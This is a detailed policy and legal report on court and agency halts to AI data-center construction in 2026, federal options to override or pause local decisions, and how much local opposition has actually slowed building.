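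On November 23, 2026, Judge Michael Doucette stopped Google's $3 billion campus in Botetourt County, Virginia. A neighboring landowner, Robert Dallas, had brought the suit (Graham, 2026, *Judge orders halt to construction on Google data center in Botetourt County*). The county's supervisors had voted 5–0 for a performance agreement with Google in June 2025, without public discussion and immediately after a closed meeting. Doucette found that they had really agreed to it in private, in violation of the state's open-government law (All Virginia News, 2026, *Botetourt board closed session on Greenfield land, secret businesses before deal vote*). The ruling came 17 months after the vote, and Google had obtained a grading permit by early September, according to the headline of Verrelli's *Roanoke Valley Field Notes* (2026).

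The county may be able to fix this quickly. Doucette said it could hold a new public hearing that followed the law, and a board that still wants the project could then vote for it again. Reports differ on how much the county would have to redo. All Virginia News reports that Doucette voided what the board did that day, while Sunil reports that later actions were voided too. Megan Rhyne, who runs the Virginia Coalition for Open Government, said courts seldom void a decision on these grounds, according to the group's *Transparency News, 11/24/26* (2026).

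A missing environmental review takes longer to fix. In September, a California judge overturned Imperial County's approval of a lot merger for a 330-megawatt AI data center. The county had treated the merger as a separate matter and had not studied the whole project, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). A full review under California law often takes a year or more.

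In Minnesota, an environmental group won a temporary restraining order against a $1 billion Google project in Pine Island before construction began. The developer put the cost of delay at about $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. At about half a percent of the project's price, that cost alone would probably not make Google abandon it.

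Federal land has its own appeals process. A judge at the Interior Department's appeals board suspended permission for a data center near Boulder City, Nevada. The Bureau of Land Management had relied on an old study of a solar plant, according to Goodlede's *Federal judge halts data center construction on public land*. Milliken (2026) reports in *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* that the project's change of focus between 2023 and 2026 was a key factor.

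### Vested rights and estoppel

A developer facing a new restriction will usually claim a vested right to finish under the old rules. States differ on when that right begins. Washington protects a developer who has filed a complete building-permit application. In Texas, the rules in force when a developer files a project's first permit application generally govern its later permits too, with exceptions for some zoning rules and urgent dangers, among others.

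To gain a vested right in California, a developer normally needs a valid permit and must then do substantial work or take on substantial costs in good-faith reliance on it. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), the state supreme court held that a new coastal law applied to a developer that had spent over $2 million preparing its land but had no building permit. A developer can get protection earlier by negotiating a development agreement that freezes the rules.

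Suppose a company has filed a complete building-permit application for a lawful use and spent $50 million on grading when the county bans data centers. The company could probably continue in Washington. In California, it might lose the project if the county had not yet issued a building permit or signed a development agreement.

Virginia falls between the two. To have a vested right there, a developer needs a significant government approval for a specific project, and must have relied on it in good faith and spent a substantial amount. The approval must also remain in effect, so a developer can't claim a vested right based on a rezoning that a court has voided.

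A vested right protects a developer from later rule changes, but the government can still enforce the earlier rules. Global AI's lawyer argued that Weld County had changed its rules after the company applied for permits and received some of them. That argument could affect whether the county's new data-center ordinance applied, but it would not excuse work that went beyond the repair permits the company already had.

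A related defense, *estoppel*, is for owners who relied on an official's mistake, but courts rarely accept it. New York City once issued a permit for a Manhattan apartment tower that was taller than the zoning allowed, then revoked it for the upper floors when construction was well advanced. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court held that the mistaken permit did not bind the city, and the owner eventually had to remove 12 stories. Virginia gives owners more protection. Officials there can't reverse a written zoning decision after 60 days if the owner has materially changed position in good-faith reliance on it, unless the decision resulted from fraud or official misconduct.

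### Hearings and compensation

A permit holder usually has a property interest in the permit, so the Constitution's due process clause requires fair procedure before the government revokes it. This normally means notice and a chance to respond. To decide what procedure is fair, courts weigh how much the holder stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and the government's reasons for acting fast.

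Danger can justify stopping work before a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors shut a coal mine immediately if it threatened public health or safety. The Court noted that an operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. An official who suspends a data center's permit over a fire risk would have strong support from that case. A general worry about AI would be much harder to defend as an emergency under a building or air-pollution law.

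If the company broke the conditions of its permit, or never had a valid one, the government generally owes no compensation for enforcing the law. If the permit was valid and the owner had a vested right, stopping the project may be a taking that requires compensation. In *Lockaway Storage v. County of Alameda* (2013), a California county approved a storage business, then blocked it under a land-use measure that voters had passed. An appeals court upheld an award of almost $1 million for about 30 months of delay. A similar delay at a large AI campus would cost far more, so a county has a strong reason to check for vested rights before it acts.

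### EPA orders

The Environmental Protection Agency can stop construction even if the state has approved it. Under section 113 of the Clean Air Act, it may prohibit construction of a major source of air pollution if the state is not following the rules for new sources. Section 167 requires the agency to prevent construction of large sources that do not meet the permit requirements for areas with clean air. A regional official usually signs these orders. An order under section 113 normally takes effect only after the company has a chance to confer with the agency, and for some violations the agency must also give 30 days' notice. The company can seek review in a federal appeals court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

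The EPA used both sections against an on-site generator at the Red Dog zinc mine in Alaska. The state had issued a permit in December 1999 without requiring the catalyst system that the EPA thought necessary. In February 2000 the EPA ordered the mine's owner not to start construction, but a month later it allowed some summer work. The Supreme Court upheld the agency's power 5–4 in *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. EPA* (2004). The EPA could use much the same power against turbines at a data center if the site was a major source and the state had approved it on terms that violated federal law.

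Section 303 lets the EPA sue to stop pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, welfare or the environment. If a lawsuit would take too long, the agency can issue its own order after consulting state and local officials. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days, or longer if the EPA files suit within that time. In May 2021 the agency used section 303 to halt the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands after accidents sprayed oil droplets on nearby homes. The owner announced an indefinite shutdown the next month.

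Section 303 expressly includes moving sources, so calling a turbine mobile would not exempt it. It would be harder to prove that ordinary turbine exhaust poses an imminent danger. There is no sign that the EPA has used any of these powers against an AI data center.

### How long the halts have lasted

Few of the data centers that officials and judges stopped in 2026 have a clear restart date.

| Project | Who stopped it | When | Latest known position |
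|---|---|---|---|
| Pine Island, Minnesota | State judge | May 22 | Still halted on June 8 |
| Newton County, Georgia | State environmental agency | About July 1 | No reported restart |
| Weld County, Colorado | County | By August 3 | County approved the project on September 9 |
| Vineland, New Jersey | City | 2026, exact date unclear | City later approved the disputed equipment |
| East Whiteland, Pennsylvania | Township | August 26 | No reported restart of the affected work |
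| Boulder City, Nevada | Interior Department judge | By September 1 | Appeal pending when the pause began |
| Imperial County, California | State judge | September 9 | Needs a full environmental review |
| Botetourt County, Virginia | State judge | November 23 | Needs a new public hearing |
| Farciennes, Belgium | Regional inspectors | November 26 | Court hearing on January 7 |

In Weld County, the approval came 37 days after the first report of citations, and some work may have continued during that time. The Vineland orders apparently did DataOne little harm. Court orders look harder to resolve, because the developer has to wait for a public body to repeat a vote or finish a study. All nine projects were still in planning or under construction, so they provide little evidence of how a court or agency would treat a data center already serving customers.

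The durations below are estimates based on these cases and on the legal procedures.

| Tool | Earliest effect | Likely duration | Can it reach an operating site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work order | Same day | Days or weeks for a missing document; months for a missing approval | Only new construction there |
| Refusal of an occupancy certificate | When the owner asks to open the building | Until the owner fixes the violation | No, but officials can revoke an existing certificate |
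| Summary suspension of a permit | Same day | Weeks or months, until the agency decides the case | Yes, if the site needs that permit to run |
| Revocation after a hearing | Usually months | Permanent, unless the company wins an appeal or gets a new permit | Yes |
| Court ruling that voids an approval | Days or weeks for a temporary order; about 5 months after the vote in Imperial County and 17 in Botetourt County | Weeks for a new hearing; a year or more for a full environmental review | Possibly, if the judge also forbids use of the site |
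| EPA order against unlawful construction | Days or weeks | Until the permit meets federal law | Mainly construction; stopping operation usually takes a lawsuit |
| EPA emergency order | Same day | Up to 60 days, or longer if the EPA sues | Yes |

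## Federal power to override local refusals or impose a national pause

President Trump's administration has offered data centers federal land and quicker federal reviews, but there is no sign that it has overridden a local zoning vote on private land. In March 2026 it advised Congress to leave zoning to the states. Some members of Congress want to halt AI data-center construction nationwide.

### Faster federal reviews

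Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. The order mostly concerns the federal approvals a project may need. It also covers the power lines, gas turbines and chip factories that data centers depend on.

The order mainly targets the National Environmental Policy Act. It directs agencies to find or write *categorical exclusions* for data-center projects, which are classes of federal action that normally have too little environmental effect to need a full study. An agency that applies one can replace a long review with a short check. The order also presumes that a federal loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger the Act. A $4 billion federal loan toward a $10 billion campus would therefore need no environmental study, unless the agency had substantial control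 over the project in some other way. A court might not accept that presumption, because the Act's wording determines what needs review.

The order also directs agencies to consult once on how common construction work could affect endangered species over ten years, instead of starting again for each campus. The order requires the Army to consider whether data centers need their own nationwide wetland permit. It also told the EPA to revise its rules, and the agency has since proposed the changes to air permits. A separate federal program can publish a schedule for a project's reviews.

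None of this helps a company that needs a rezoning. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state law, but an executive order is not a statute and can only direct agencies in using powers they already have. Congress has given no agency the power to zone private land for data centers. MultiState adds that the order does little about grid connections, often one of the longest waits.

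### What the preemption plans leave to the states

Trump's second order, Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, is mainly about state laws that regulate AI models. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and make states with them ineligible for some broadband money.

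The order asked two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The draft may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". The last six words are ambiguous, and the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats them as an opening for preemption. This exception probably lets the advisers propose permitting rules for large projects of every kind, such as a deadline for state decisions, but not a law aimed only at state rules on data centers.

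Snell & Wilmer's *Building in Arizona’s Data Center Boom*, a law firm's guide, concludes that this exemption protects zoning, water and noise rules and also shields them from the Justice Department's task force. The second conclusion goes further than the text, because the exemption limits only the advisers' draft, and the sections on lawsuits and funding have no equivalent. The Center for American Progress made the same point about funding, according to The Regulatory Review. Still, an ordinary zoning code is hard to describe as a "State AI law", so most counties probably have little to fear from either section.

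The resulting recommendations, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are clearer. They advise Congress not to preempt state zoning laws or states' authority to decide where AI infrastructure goes. They recommend that Congress streamline only federal permitting, so that AI companies can generate their own power.

The framework would protect a statewide pause less clearly. It would protect zoning and laws of general applicability, but Governor Hochul's order in New York is neither, because it withholds environmental permits and singles out data centers. The framework also recommends forbidding states to "regulate AI development". If Congress enacted that wording, a company could argue that a pause on AI data centers regulates AI development. For now the framework is only advice to Congress and does not affect New York's order.

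### What Congress could do

Congress could probably override local refusals, since data centers serve customers across state lines. It could declare that local bans do not apply to certain data centers, or create a federal license that replaces local approval. But it can't order a county board to vote for a rezoning, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not command state and local officials to carry out federal policy.

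The federal government can already override state or local refusals for some other infrastructure. A company with a federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline can take the land it needs by eminent domain, and local zoning can't block the route. For power lines in designated corridors, FERC can issue a permit if a state refuses one or takes more than a year to decide. In a Bloomberg Law story posted by the law firm Bracewell (2026), lawyers cited pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents for preempting local data-center bans. Bracewell's Scott Segal said the eventual conclusion would never be "that we don't build data centers".

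The politics are much less favorable. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A year later, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), the House passed by a wide margin a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers the full cost of their electricity. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) doubts that even state legislatures, which have overridden local zoning to get housing built, will do the same for data centers, because they are so unpopular.

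### Building on federal land

The administration can offer federal land without a new statute. Officials hope this will speed up construction and "overcome growing local opposition", according to a news story quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Executive Order 14318 directed the Interior and Energy departments to make sites available and the Defense Department to lease suitable land on military bases.

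The Constitution gives Congress control of federal property, so a county generally can't use zoning to forbid something a federal agency has authorized there. State environmental law is harder to avoid. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit for a private mine in a national forest. The Court distinguished limiting environmental damage from deciding how the land may be used. A data center on federal land would therefore normally need the state's air permit, and a governor could probably delay it by pausing those permits.

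The Energy Department has offered sites where the government once made or studied nuclear materials.

| Federal site | Plan | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 8 GW of computing and 10 GW of new power generation | Groundbreaking in March 2026; first capacity due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW campus with 2 GW of new gas power | Developers chosen by July 2026; completion due in 2031 |
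| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Data centers on two parcels totaling 245 acres | Department turned down all proposals for now |
| Savannah River, South Carolina, and Idaho National Laboratory | Data centers with their own power generation | Department asked for proposals in 2025 |

Portsmouth is the furthest along. SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank group, broke ground on March 20, according to the Department of Energy (2026). An application for a grid connection covers an initial phase of 800 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank's 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure*. In August OpenAI announced a ten-year lease there, with Nvidia guaranteeing up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) notes that the campus will also use private land, where federal ownership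 of the neighboring site does not protect the developer from zoning.

OpenAI will rent from SB Energy, so its lease does not show that the government has finished leasing the land. In April the Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) said the project was on "leased land". But Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reports that in late August a department spokesman said the agency was focusing on "completing and signing" leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. At least some of the paperwork was apparently unfinished five months after the groundbreaking.

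At Paducah, the Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025 and announced its choice of Brookfield and NextEra Energy in July 2026. That took about eight months, only slightly less than a rezoning in Prince William County. The agreement to supply power also still needs approval from a state body, the Kentucky Public Service Commission, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

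Neither site has yet shown that building on federal land can overcome a local refusal. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky said that state and local officials strongly supported the Paducah project. The two counties surrounding Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoria, but these do not apply inside the city. The department's only stated reason for turning down the Oak Ridge proposals was that it was focusing its resources on the other two sites.

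Federal land is also in the wrong place for many developers. The federal government owns about 80% of Nevada but less than 1% of New York, where the longest-running statewide pause is in force. Leasing federal land can also create new legal risk, because the lease is a federal decision that opponents can challenge under federal environmental law, as they did near Boulder City.

### Emergency and defense-production powers

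The most aggressive option is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to put national-defense work first. In the closest precedent, the oil company Sable complained that California was using regulations to stop it from producing and moving oil. Sable asked the Energy Department to order it to operate its oilfield and pipeline, so that it could follow the federal order instead of state law. The department issued the order on March 13, 2026, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank.

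Ten days earlier, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) had concluded that this was lawful. Its opinion relied partly on the energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025, when he blamed "dangerous State and local policies" in the Northeast and on the West Coast. The National Law Review warned that the reasoning could extend to the siting of energy infrastructure if the government can show a link to national defense or domestic energy.

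A data-center developer whose campus was refused by a county could try the same approach, asking the federal government to order it to build and then arguing that the order displaced the zoning code. The scope of the president's authority depends on the Act's definition of national defense, according to the Mercatus Center. That definition includes "military and energy production or construction", so the campus's power plant would be easier to defend than its data halls. To cover the data halls, the government would probably have to show that they directly supported military work or protected critical infrastructure. It could use the kind of evidence it offered when it intervened for xAI, but that evidence would be much less convincing for a campus that mostly served a consumer chatbot.

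Another difference is that Sable already had an oilfield and a pipeline, while a company whose rezoning has failed has never had a right to put a data center on its land. Courts expect very clear language from Congress before they read a federal law as displacing the states' traditional control over land use, and the Defense Production Act does not mention zoning. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides federal agencies, but judges don't have to follow it.

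Title III of the Act lets the president buy or finance industrial goods "without regard to the limitations of existing law". The Roosevelt Institute (2022) argued that a president could use this phrase to build clean energy projects despite state and local law. Trump has since issued Title III determinations covering energy infrastructure, and Mondaq's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* suggests they could support large-scale construction. But in the statute, the phrase applies to the government's purchases and sales, so a court could easily decide that it frees federal officials from the usual contracting rules without excusing the seller from local zoning.

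Declaring an emergency does not by itself give the president these powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no statute authorized it. A president who overrode a county's refusal would need a statute that covered data centers, and would almost certainly have to prove in court that it did. The lawsuit might delay the developer longer than building elsewhere would.

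### The proposed national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, in June.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, construction or upgrading of an AI data center could not "commence or proceed" from the day the bill became law. The word "proceed" makes the bill much stricter than most local moratoria, because crews would have to stop work on half-finished halls that already had every permit. Existing data centers could keep running, but the bill's definition includes server racks, so replacing old chips with better ones might count as a forbidden upgrade.

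The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site that could draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. The 20-megawatt threshold is a fifteenth of what xAI's first Memphis site uses.

The pause has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more further laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to:

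- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- ensure that new data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs;
- let affected communities approve or reject each data center.

Senators who wanted to keep the pause could therefore do so by blocking the later law. Owners of unfinished projects would probably seek compensation for a taking, and an open-ended halt would give them a better argument than the Lake Tahoe landowners had.

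The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. The ban is meant to keep construction from moving abroad, though it would not restrain a country that makes its own chips. Enforcement at home is less developed. The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for building during the pause. The Justice Department would presumably have to ask a court for an order.

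Neither version is close to passing. Both bills are in committee, and the House version has 15 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the proposal, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. To become law, the moratorium would also need the signature of a president who is promoting data centers, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

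### Bills to protect local control

U.S. Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, has proposed a bill that would leave the decision with states and towns. The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), drafted in August, would forbid the head of a federal agency to "override, bypass, or displace" state or local siting and permitting authority over data centers on non-federal land. It would also bar agencies from making federal money for a data center conditional on a town giving up that authority.

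The bill would block most uses of the Defense Production Act against a county, since presidents normally use the Act through agency heads. It would not affect leases of federal land or stop a state from overriding its own towns, as West Virginia has done. It also would not prevent a later Congress from preempting local law.

The wording of Barrett's bill could also weaken federal enforcement, because it protects state permitting authority in general, including approvals. If a state approved a data center's turbines on terms that violated federal law, the company could cite the bill to argue that the EPA no longer had the power to stop construction, which it used at the Red Dog mine. Adding a sentence that preserves federal pollution law would avoid this.

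Representative Rob Bresnahan's bill, H.R. 9262, addresses the problem Saline Township faced when a developer's lawsuit was too expensive to fight. Bresnahan, a Republican from northeastern Pennsylvania, wants to protect small towns that refuse a data center from "the legal wrath of billion-dollar corporations", according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026). His bill would help many townships more than Barrett's, because developers' lawsuits threaten them more immediately than federal agencies do.

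Congress does not appear to have acted on any of these bills since the November elections. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### National speed and local control

The administration argues for speed on the grounds that the whole country benefits from leading in AI, while a county board considers only its own residents. When announcing the Paducah project, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said federal land would help the United States win "the AI race". Trump has also urged communities to welcome data centers for their jobs and tax revenue, according to *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (St. George, 2026).

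The jobs argument is much stronger for the construction period than for the decades afterward. The companies expect 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent jobs at Portsmouth, and 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent jobs at Paducah. That is 13 or 14 construction jobs for every permanent one at each site. The investment at Paducah comes to more than $160 million per permanent job.

Supporters of local control reply that most of the nuisance stays near the site, and that some codes were not written for buildings that use this much power and water. ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition* describes the moratorium in Rochester Hills, Michigan, as a way to get time to update such a code, and argues that a town can want that without opposing AI. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* recommends that Congress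 state explicitly that the president can't use emergency powers to override local zoning.

The AI Now Institute also supports a national moratorium, because local control does not work well against harms that cross boundaries, such as higher electricity bills. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that moved from Memphis across the state line but still affected the air the same people breathe. This is a good argument for some national rules, such as limits on turbine pollution or on passing costs to other customers, but a weaker one for stopping every AI data center, including those whose neighbors want them.

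Congress could also reduce delays without taking away local governments' power to refuse. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, local governments still decide where cell towers go, but they must act within a reasonable time, put refusals in writing and support them with substantial evidence, and they may not effectively prohibit wireless service. A similar law for data centers would give developers a quicker answer and still let towns reject a bad site. If it also barred towns from effectively prohibiting data centers, it would threaten the permanent bans that voters approved in 2026.

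## Whether refusals and pauses have slowed construction

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted 120 American data-center projects blocked or delayed by local opposition in the first half of 2026, compared with 48 in all of 2025. In the same six months, the capacity under construction in North America nearly doubled, according to the real-estate firm JLL.

These numbers are compatible because a refused project may stop for good, move to another site, or go ahead late at the original one. Most published totals combine these outcomes and include some projects that might never have opened anyway.

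### The $64 billion figure

News stories still often say that opponents have blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centers. The number comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers research from May 2024 to March 2025. It lists 16 projects, six blocked ($18 billion) and ten delayed ($46 billion). A few of the events are older. Cascade Locks, Oregon, for example, lost its project in July 2023, after voters recalled two port officials who had supported it.

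Data Center Watch counts a project as *blocked* if local authorities refused it or the developer withdrew it because of opposition, and as *delayed* if opposition disrupted its schedule but the developer was still seeking approval. When a developer withdraws a project and proposes a similar one nearby, the second counts as a new project, so the first stays in the blocked total at full value.

This rule greatly affects the total. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024, and that project makes up more than three-quarters of the blocked value. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project in the Buckeye area with the mayor's support.

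The delayed group is just as uneven. In Fort Worth, Texas, the city council approved a $750 million campus two months after the zoning commission voted against it. A data center in Santa Clara, California, was delayed five months, and its listed value of $79 million is only what the developer paid for the property. The largest entry is the Prince William Digital Gateway, at $24.7 billion. It was still planned in March 2025, but QTS ended it in July 2026, so the original report now understates that loss.

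Tract's project and the Digital Gateway together account for 60% of Data Center Watch's $64 billion total. Tract's project probably moved to a nearby site, and the Digital Gateway ended after more than five years. Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since utilities, infrastructure and the market also affect them.

### Newer totals

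Data Center Watch has published several totals since. Fortune (2026) reported the group's figures for the second quarter of 2025, and Fortune (2026) later gave the total for that year. The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Compiler | Projects | Value | Outcomes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024–March 2025 | Data Center Watch | 16 | $64 billion | Blocked or delayed |
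| April–June 2025 | Data Center Watch | 20 | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

Adding the rows together could count the same project more than once, because some periods overlap and a dispute that lasts a year could appear in several quarters. Such repeats would also inflate the count of 120 projects for the first half of 2026. Data Center Watch sells its recent project lists instead of publishing them, so outsiders can't easily check for duplicates.

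The last row happens to match the first in number and value, but it comes from a different compiler and uses a stricter definition. Relae, a climate-services company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only projects that stopped. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and ended four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Relae had counted seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) puts the total since 2024 at $271 million, which must be a misprint, probably for $271 billion.

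Counts of outright cancellations are much smaller than Data Center Watch's totals, but they also show that refusals have become much more common. Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025* reports that Heatmap found 25 cancellations in 2025, with a combined capacity of 4.7 gigawatts. Fortune gives the same number for 2025, up from six in 2024, and more than 20 for the first quarter of 2026.

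### Projects that might never have opened

Announced campuses can be as speculative as the grid requests in Texas. Latitude Media reports that developers often announce several at once to find out which can get permits and electricity fastest. If three towns refuse a developer's proposals and a fourth accepts, a tracker could record three blocked projects even though the developer meant to build only one.

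The SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives examples of announcements that forecasters took too literally. Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas, with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. Cloudburst, another Texas developer, planned to open 50 megawatts in 2026, but some public estimates listed its whole 1.2-gigawatt site for that year. The article treats a project as fairly serious once it has at least two of three things: land, a definite source of power, and permits.

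Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators, expects companies to use only about 25% of the power planned for giant data centers (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). It also found that cancellations in early 2026 typically came while developers were still acquiring land or seeking zoning. In the cases it described, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure.

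Two projects in the original Data Center Watch list have both a price and a capacity, and both come to $10 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $198 billion blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 represents, as a rough estimate, 20 gigawatts. If only a quarter of that would have gone into use anyway, about 5 gigawatts was at stake, and part of that was delayed or moved rather than lost. However, the quarter is an average for giant projects, and those that attract opposition may be more or less likely than the rest to go into use.

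### Construction during the same period

JLL's count of North American capacity under construction rose from more than 35 gigawatts at the end of 2025 (GlobeSt, 2026) to 66 gigawatts in mid-2026. Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record*, adds that customers had already committed to 95% of that capacity.

The real-estate firm CBRE covers only eight established markets, including Northern Virginia, Dallas and Phoenix, and its figures show a temporary fall.

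| Date | Under construction in CBRE's eight markets |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 6,350 MW |
| Mid-2025 | 5,243 MW |
| End of 2025 | About 5,990 MW |
| Mid-2026 | 7,481 MW |

The first two figures come from GlobeSt (2025) and the last from CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). The figure for the end of 2025 is calculated from CBRE's statement that construction grew 24.8% in the next six months. Construction fell by about 6% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, the first annual decline since 2020. In March 2026, CBRE blamed permitting, zoning and the difficulty of finding enough power, according to GlobeSt (2026). In its August report, CBRE mentioned only power-related delays. The 2025 decline is the best sign in the national figures that approvals may have slowed construction, but CBRE doesn't separate the effect of permits from that of electricity.

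Completed capacity kept growing too. Supply in the eight markets rose 33.7% in the year to mid-2026, to 10.9 gigawatts.

Real-estate firms depend partly on what developers tell them, and both JLL and CBRE earn money from data-center deals. Satellite images offer a check on their data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using them because permits and company statements are not reliable enough on their own. The research group Epoch AI combines satellite images, permits and company statements to date construction and estimate each site's power. It now tracks 99 large AI sites worldwide, with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. On November 18, when Epoch AI tracked 96 sites, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* showed 76 of them operating and 20 under construction.

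The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Permits have evidently not kept companies from building ever larger sites. But Epoch AI ranks xAI's Colossus 2 as the world's largest site, and xAI powered it with turbines that had no air permits, so its speed doesn't show how fast a company can build if it waits for every approval.

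Epoch AI finds sites mainly through announcements and news reports and then looks for construction. Its images can show whether a company is building, but not whether a developer gave up on a campus before clearing the land. In September its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

SemiAnalysis, which also uses satellite images, reaches a total close to JLL's. In October, its *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) put capacity under construction at 60 gigawatts. It identified 40 well-advanced campuses due in 2027, totaling more than 24 gigawatts. By comparison, SemiAnalysis estimated in October that local restrictions had delayed about 2.3 gigawatts.

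### What holds projects up

Late openings are common, but local refusals cause only some of them. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, found that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The firm had recorded only nine cancellations, and it expected trouble at 30% to 50% of the 140 projects planned for 2026. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists limited power, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment as the main causes.

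Headlines based on these estimates said that half of the year's American data centers faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues think that figure is far too high. Sightline found about 5 gigawatts under construction out of 12 due in the United States in 2026, while SemiAnalysis's satellite images showed more than that under construction at the sites of just two companies. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves by only about 1%, and its forecast for leased ones by less than 5%.

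Foley & Lardner's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026), based on a January 2026 survey, found that about half of respondents named energy supply as the greatest obstacle to development, and that projects most often broke down over regulation and permitting. These findings are compatible because a shortage of electricity limits the number of good sites, and a developer that has found one can still lose it to a county vote. Respondents thought permitting might get easier by 2030, but they answered before the statewide pauses.

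The table compares the waits. Unless it says otherwise, the figures come from Knuhtsen and colleagues.

| Cause | Reported wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas |
| Gas turbines | Several years |
| Transformers and other electrical equipment | More than a year for most critical items; 3–5 years for one transformer part |
| Rezoning | 9–12 months in Prince William County |
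| Case-by-case air permit | 285–365 days under Texas's targets |
| Skilled labor | No overall figure |
| Chips | No overall figure |

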